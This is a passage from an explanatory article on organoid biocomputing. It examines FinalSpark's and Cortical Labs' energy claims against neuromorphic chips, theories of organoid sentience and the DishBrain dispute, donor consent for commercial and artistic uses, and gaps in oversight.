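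Anzà and colleagues also describe three possible comparisons for an organoid's energy use. They think comparing an organoid with the brain makes the organoid look better than it should, because most of the brain's 20 watts goes on upkeep, such as maintaining ion gradients and regulating blood flow, rather than on hard computation. Comparing it with the training of a large AI model is even more misleading in the organoid's favor, since no organoid does anything similar. They think neuromorphic chips may be the fairest comparison, because the chips do the same sort of small, spike-based tasks. This comparison is also the least favorable to organoids. To process one spike at one connection (a synaptic operation), Intel's Loihi chip uses 23.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and SpiNNaker2 uses about 10.

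The CL1's measured power illustrates how demanding this standard is. At Loihi's rate, 22.7 watts would power about 960 billion synaptic operations a second, or 4.8 million for each of 200,000 neurons. Talavera and Ulmann put the brain at about a thousand connections per neuron. With that many, every neuron in the CL1 would have to fire 4,800 times a second to match Loihi, which is far faster than neurons can fire. The gap is very large even allowing for two biases against the CL1: its 22.7 watts cover a complete system while Loihi's figure doesn't, and a living synapse does more than a silicon one.

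The energy a task uses depends on how long it takes as well as how much power it draws. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), a simulation of a worm's nervous system drew about 0.5 watts on Loihi 2, while a conventional simulator on a small Jetson computer drew 1.8 to 1.9 times as much. The saving in energy was much larger, mainly because Loihi 2 finished sooner. Living neurons are slow compared with electronics, so their low power may not mean low energy per task.

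The energy used per task also depends on how researchers divide up the energy for life support, which runs whether or not the tissue is computing. Over six months, a CL1 at its median power uses about 99 kilowatt-hours. That would be 99 kilowatt-hours per task if it completed only one task in that time, or 23 joules per task if it completed one every second. Anzà and colleagues want researchers to state how they divide this energy and to test how much the result changes under other choices.

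The total should also include the energy used to grow the tissue. FinalSpark's organoids need 12 weeks of growth and then seem to spend an average of about 23 days on the electrodes. Some materials may also matter more than their weight suggests. Anzà and colleagues point to growth factors, the signalling proteins that steer stem cells towards becoming neurons. A laboratory uses only micrograms of them, but manufacturers produce them in mammalian cell cultures to pharmaceutical standards. Assessments commonly ignore inputs below 1% of total mass, which would leave growth factors out.

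### Could larger systems share the overheads?

Supporters of biocomputing can reply that these are small, early systems, and that larger ones would spread the same equipment over much more tissue. This is plausible for life support, because an incubator uses little extra power when it holds more organoids, and FinalSpark already keeps thousands of them on shakers. Judging by the cultivated-meat figure, an industrial plant might use only about five times as much power per kilogram as the brain.

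The electronics are harder to share, because every added organoid needs its own electrodes and amplifiers and produces more data to process. Magliaro and Ahluwalia estimate that the electronics use about 12,000 times as much power as the life support, so their total would hardly change even if the life support used no power.

The CL1 racks show no energy saving so far. DataCentreNews UK's *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (2026) gives Cortical Labs' figure of about 600 watts for 20 units, while ChannelLife US reports 850 to 1,000 watts for 30. Both work out to around 30 watts per unit, no less than a single unit uses on its own. But each CL1 has its own life support, so the racks don't really test whether sharing it would save energy.

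A proper test would measure a whole installation's energy use at the wall socket as the number of organoids increased, and include the energy for growing replacements. *Constructive community race* (2025) describes similar measurements in neuromorphic computing, where teams metered the SpiNNaker system's boards, network switch, power supplies and cooling fans together, then divided the energy by the number of synaptic events. For organoids to save energy, consumption per organoid would have to fall as the system grew, and useful output would have to grow as fast as the amount of tissue. The energy per completed task would also have to be lower than that of the best silicon system for the same task.

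The Braille experiment could provide a functional unit, one correctly identified letter, though *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* reports no power measurement. With one touch a second and 83% accuracy, the energy per correct letter in joules would be the system's total power in watts divided by 0.83. Even without a measurement, we can predict that the organoid version would use more energy per correct letter, because the classifier did about as well without the organoids. The organoid version needed the same sensor, encoding software and classifier, plus the organoids and everything that keeps them alive.

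## Moral status of the organoids and consent of the cell donors

People might object to building computers from human neurons even if the Neuroplatform saved a great deal of energy. One objection is that the organoids might have moral status, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake. Another concerns the consent of the people whose cells FinalSpark uses. The two issues need separate answers because a company could wrong a donor even if the organoid had no inner life.

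### Could an organoid have interests?

The debate about moral status is mostly about sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A FinalSpark organoid has about 10,000 neurons and no body, blood vessels or sense organs. It receives almost nothing except electric current and chemicals.

An organoid's small size doesn't settle whether it could be sentient, because the organization of neurons matters more than their number. Birch (2024) points out in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* that bees have only about a million neurons, and he thinks we should take seriously the possibility that they are sentient. The human cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, yet it seems to contribute nothing to conscious experience.

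Theories of consciousness disagree about which kind of organization matters. Researchers developed them mostly from people and animals with whole brains, in which a cortex, a brainstem and a body occur together. An organoid can have one of these features without the others, so theories that agree about a healthy person can disagree about an organoid. The table applies the main positions Birch describes to FinalSpark's forebrain organoids:

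| What sentience or consciousness depends on | What the organoid has |
|---|---|
| The midbrain, at the top of the brainstem | No midbrain |
| The neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain | Some cortex-like cells, but no brainstem to regulate them |
| Certain computations, such as sharing information widely across the brain | Connected neurons, but no published evidence of these computations |
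| Parts of the prefrontal cortex found only in primates | No such region |
| Causal integration, in any kind of system | Connected neurons, which may be enough |

The last row is integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators. It identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi), which is roughly how much a system's causal powers as a whole exceed those of its parts. Interconnected neurons can have some Φ without a body or a task, so organoids could more easily count as conscious under this theory than under the others in the table.

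Birch objects that the strong version of the theory implies that kidney organoids are conscious too, and he considers it too speculative to guide policy. Its supporters would dispute that, but even they have no theory yet of what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant. On their account, an organoid could be conscious without being sentient.

Clinicians can assess whether unresponsive patients are conscious by stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and calculating how complex the electrical response is. Researchers could try something similar on the Neuroplatform, but nobody knows what score would indicate consciousness in an organoid, because the clinical test was validated on people who could say whether they had been conscious.

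Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, argue that consciousness depends on embodiment. Their argument concerns organoids with no sensory input or motor output. The thousands on FinalSpark's shakers fit that description, but an organoid fits it less well when a program turns touch into stimulation or uses the organoid's spikes to move something. Still, these connections are a very limited substitute for a body, and they don't give the organoid a body of its own to maintain or protect.

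Some philosophers propose four qualities besides sentience that could give an entity moral status. An entity has an evaluative stance if things can matter to it, self-directedness if it has some awareness of itself, agency if it can act on its own goals, and other-directedness if it has a concern with others that goes beyond exchanging signals. They exclude problem-solving because ordinary computers can do it.

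No published experiment has shown that a FinalSpark organoid meets any of the four criteria. In a closed-loop experiment, the experimenter's program supplies the goal, even though the organoid's responses may look like agency. The philosophers who proposed these criteria think it is too soon to attribute any moral status to brain organoids. Their moral status may eventually be a matter of degree. *When to create embryos or organoids for research*, a 2025 paper, allows for partial moral status in proportion to an entity's capacities.

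### The dispute over DishBrain

The best-known claim of sentience in cultured neurons came from Cortical Labs, the company that makes the CL1. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected flat cultures of human or mouse neurons to a simulated game of Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the firing of other neurons moved the paddle. The cultures received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss and a brief, predictable burst after a hit. Their rallies became longer during a session, but the controls' rallies did not.

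Kagan and colleagues used the free energy principle to predict that the neurons would avoid surprising input. They called the cultures sentient, meaning "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. This definition is much weaker than the usual one in ethics. Read loosely, it almost covers a thermostat, which senses and responds to temperature.

Thirty researchers objected in a letter to the same journal, *Neuron*. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Judging by the authors' reply to the letter, the critics' complaints included unsupported terminology, overselling, missing citations and the risk of ethical debates based on misunderstandings.

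In that reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) said they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense. In the free energy literature, "surprise" and "belief" also have technical meanings that don't require a conscious mind. They pointed out that the published paper defined sentience, acknowledged that its introduction had left out some earlier work, and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

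The reply clarifies what they meant, but it is a weak defence of the title. Many people see a title without reading the definition, and in animal ethics and law the word already refers to feeling. Birch recommends against the weaker usage for this reason. The experiment may still be good evidence of learning, because a culture could get better at Pong without experiencing anything. Matthew Owen similarly told Undark (2025) that some senses of "learn" imply consciousness and others don't, and that organoids most likely do not learn in the conscious sense.

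### Does dopamine feel like a reward?

FinalSpark's vocabulary can cause a similar confusion. Jordan and colleagues describe using dopamine to "reward the network", and Scientific American calls dopamine a "feel-good neurotransmitter".

In machine learning, a reward is only a number that makes a program more likely to repeat what it did. Dopamine could play a comparable role in an organoid by changing the connections between neurons. This is plausible because FinalSpark's organoids express some genes typical of the striatum, a region where dopamine affects learning. But a chemical can change connections without producing a pleasant feeling. Even in whole animals, dopamine seems to have more to do with motivation and learning than with pleasure.

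Organoids have no pain receptors, but this alone doesn't show that they can't suffer. *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* points out that suffering includes more than pain, and gives sensory deprivation as an example. If organoids were conscious, the ones left unstimulated on a shaker might be worse off than the ones in experiments.

### Precaution before evidence?

Birch proposes a way to act without first settling which theory is right. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough is known to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. He argues that decision-makers should then consider which precautions are proportionate.

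For organoids, Birch suggests a "brainstem rule". An organoid becomes a candidate for sentience if it develops, or connects to, a working brainstem or an artificial equivalent that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. He chose this threshold because theorists with very different views agree that a human without a functioning brainstem is not sentient. He proposes it as a sufficient condition, so other features could also make an organoid a candidate.

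FinalSpark's forebrain organoids do not meet the rule, but two developments could bring the company closer to meeting it. FinalSpark may start to grow other brain regions from pluripotent cells, and its users can write programs that regulate an organoid's activity around the clock. Birch specifically warns about attempts to build an artificial brainstem, although an ordinary closed-loop program is far from being one.

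He also sees early warning signs in work by Trujillo and colleagues, who grew cortical organoids for ten months. A statistical model trained on the brain waves of premature babies could estimate the age of the older organoids better than chance. This doesn't make the organoids equivalent to a baby's brain, because the model was based on similarities and left out many differences. But FinalSpark has kept an organoid on electrodes for as long as seven months, after 12 weeks of growth, so at least one of its organoids also reached an age of about ten months.

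The company could look for some of these signs itself. Its database stores a spike count for every minute, which would be enough to reveal a daily cycle. Researchers would have to rule out simpler causes, such as the automatic replacement of the fluid every day or two. Slow brain waves would be harder to find in the archive, which holds mostly short recordings of the signal around spikes.

Other authors would act sooner than Birch. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, would treat organoids as conscious whenever their consciousness is uncertain and assuming they lack it might harm them. Researchers could then ask what kinds of experience an organoid might have. Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, suggest applying existing rules for research on sentient animals to the organoids that raise concern.

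Sceptics reply that "possible" can mean either "not ruled out" or "reasonably likely", and that only the second should trigger restrictions. Current organoids lack the structures and behaviour that are evidence of sentience in animals, and premature rules could delay treatments for brain disease. On present evidence, the sceptics seem right that FinalSpark's organoids don't need the protections given to animals. Birch largely agrees about current organoids, so in practice he and the sceptics disagree mostly about how early to prepare.

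The downside of caution also depends on what the research is for. Caution could harm patients if it delayed medical research, but in biocomputing it would postpone an energy saving that nobody has demonstrated. So if organoids ever became sentience candidates, using them for computing would be harder to justify than using them for medicine.

### What did the donors agree to?

The question of donor consent doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. Jordan and colleagues state that their work needed no ethical approval "because only commercially available established cell lines were used". They name ThermoFisher as the supplier but don't identify the cell line, so readers can't tell from the paper which consent form the donor signed.

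TechEBlog later reported that FinalSpark's stem cells come from the skin of anonymous donors, through a facility in Japan. This may differ from earlier accounts because the company changed suppliers when it began working from pluripotent cells, or because the blog simplified a longer supply chain. Either way, buying an established line may remove the need for a new ethics review, but it doesn't show that the donor agreed to this use.

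Under broad consent, a donor agrees to a wide range of future research without knowing the details. One good reason for this is that stem cell lines can last for decades, and nobody can predict every use. Asking again for each project would be slow, and impossible if the supplier has removed the information that identifies the donor. The donor also faces little physical risk from an experiment on cells in another country.

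The argument for asking donors about specific uses is that some uses may matter to them even when they carry no physical risk. Someone who gives skin to help study disease may not expect it to become brain tissue that a company rents out by the month. Cells from one donor can supply thousands of organoids, and an anonymous donor may have no practical way to object. Asking separately about computing, commercial rental and art would take little effort at the time of donation.

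That would not help with existing lines whose donors nobody can contact, but FinalSpark could grow future organoids from a line with explicit donor consent.

### A touch in a gallery, a pulse in Vevey

For their bachelor's thesis, Busby and Egger (2025) built *Soma*, an installation with an artificial skin that visitors can press. Each touch sends an impulse to a living organoid, and the organoid's response moves the skin. Busby and Egger wanted to make biocomputing more transparent and encourage people to think about a future in which biological material does the work of computers.

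A visitor's touch is probably no worse for the organoid than a researcher's experiment, since both arrive as electrical pulses. But the difference could be considerable for the donor. Consent to "research" might cover a scientific study of touch, but it is much less clear that it covers an exhibition. A donor could value the benefit to public education and still not want to be part of an artwork.

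Other artists have avoided parts of this problem. Before he died in 2021, the composer Alvin Lucier consented specifically to an artwork in which an organoid grown from his blood cells plays cymbal-like instruments in a gallery. Toka, Paterakis and Flatley (2025) used recordings of organoid activity for their installation *Simulacra Naturae*, so visitors can't harm an organoid, although the recordings still come from somebody's cells.

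SOMA's publicity also affects how visitors understand the organoid. FinalSpark's *Our update on biocomputers* (2025) describes "a quiet dialogue" and tells the visitor, "Your touch, its answer." This poetic language, written for an art project, suggests that the organoid has a mind, which the evidence doesn't support. FinalSpark asks more openly in *What happens when artists meet biological computing?* whether people will interact differently with a computer because they know it contains living neurons.

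### Who oversees this work?

Researchers in organoid intelligence have proposed building ethics into the work from the start. Smirnova and colleagues (2023) call this "embedded ethics", in which ethicists, scientists and members of the public identify problems as the research proceeds and use what they learn to guide it. The Baltimore declaration, which came out of an early workshop on organoid intelligence, likewise calls on researchers to explore biocomputing while addressing its ethical implications, but both proposals are voluntary.

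The 2021 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which are not law, generally exempt laboratory work on organoids from specialised review. The society found no evidence of consciousness or pain perception that would justify such review, but warned that more complex organoids might raise new issues.

Swiss law also seems to leave a gap. The Human Research Act covers research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, but excludes anonymised biological material. The stem cell law covers cells from embryos, and the animal welfare law protects animals. A computing experiment on reprogrammed cells from an anonymous adult therefore probably falls outside all three, which is consistent with the ethics statement by Jordan and colleagues.

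Calls for stronger oversight have grown since 2025. In November 2025, seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers met at Asilomar in California. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) reports that no international body monitors the field, and that university review boards assess one protocol at a time. The meeting's participants wanted a decentralised international system that would monitor research continuously and offer practical guidance, including on donor consent.

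They suggested that funders and journals could require researchers to document their ethics reviews. This would have less effect on a private company, which can rent out organoids without a grant or a publication. When it did publish, FinalSpark only explained in its ethics statement why the work had needed no approval. A more useful requirement might be to name the cell line and state whether the donor's consent covers computing and commercial use.

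In October 2026, the UK's Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced an alliance of regulators, funders, tissue banks and research organisations to write national guidance on neural organoid research. According to the council's announcement, *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, the alliance's work will include organoids combined with computational technologies, and the guidance is likely to address consent and the meaning of sentience. The guidance would not bind FinalSpark, which is in Switzerland, but British universities that use the Neuroplatform, such as Bristol, might adopt it.

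Jordan told Scientific American in 2024 that he was looking for philosophers and researchers with the "cultural background to help us answer these ethical questions". Advisers could help FinalSpark decide what to monitor and what to ask of donors, but advisers it chose itself would not be a substitute for independent review.

Jordan defends the use of human cells by saying that "human neurons are the best at learning". Andrew Adamatzky, who studies computing with fungi, told the same magazine that his approach is ethically simpler. Mouse neurons would also avoid the question of human donor consent, though not that of sentience. To justify using human cells by their ability to learn, FinalSpark will need to test them against the alternatives on the same task.
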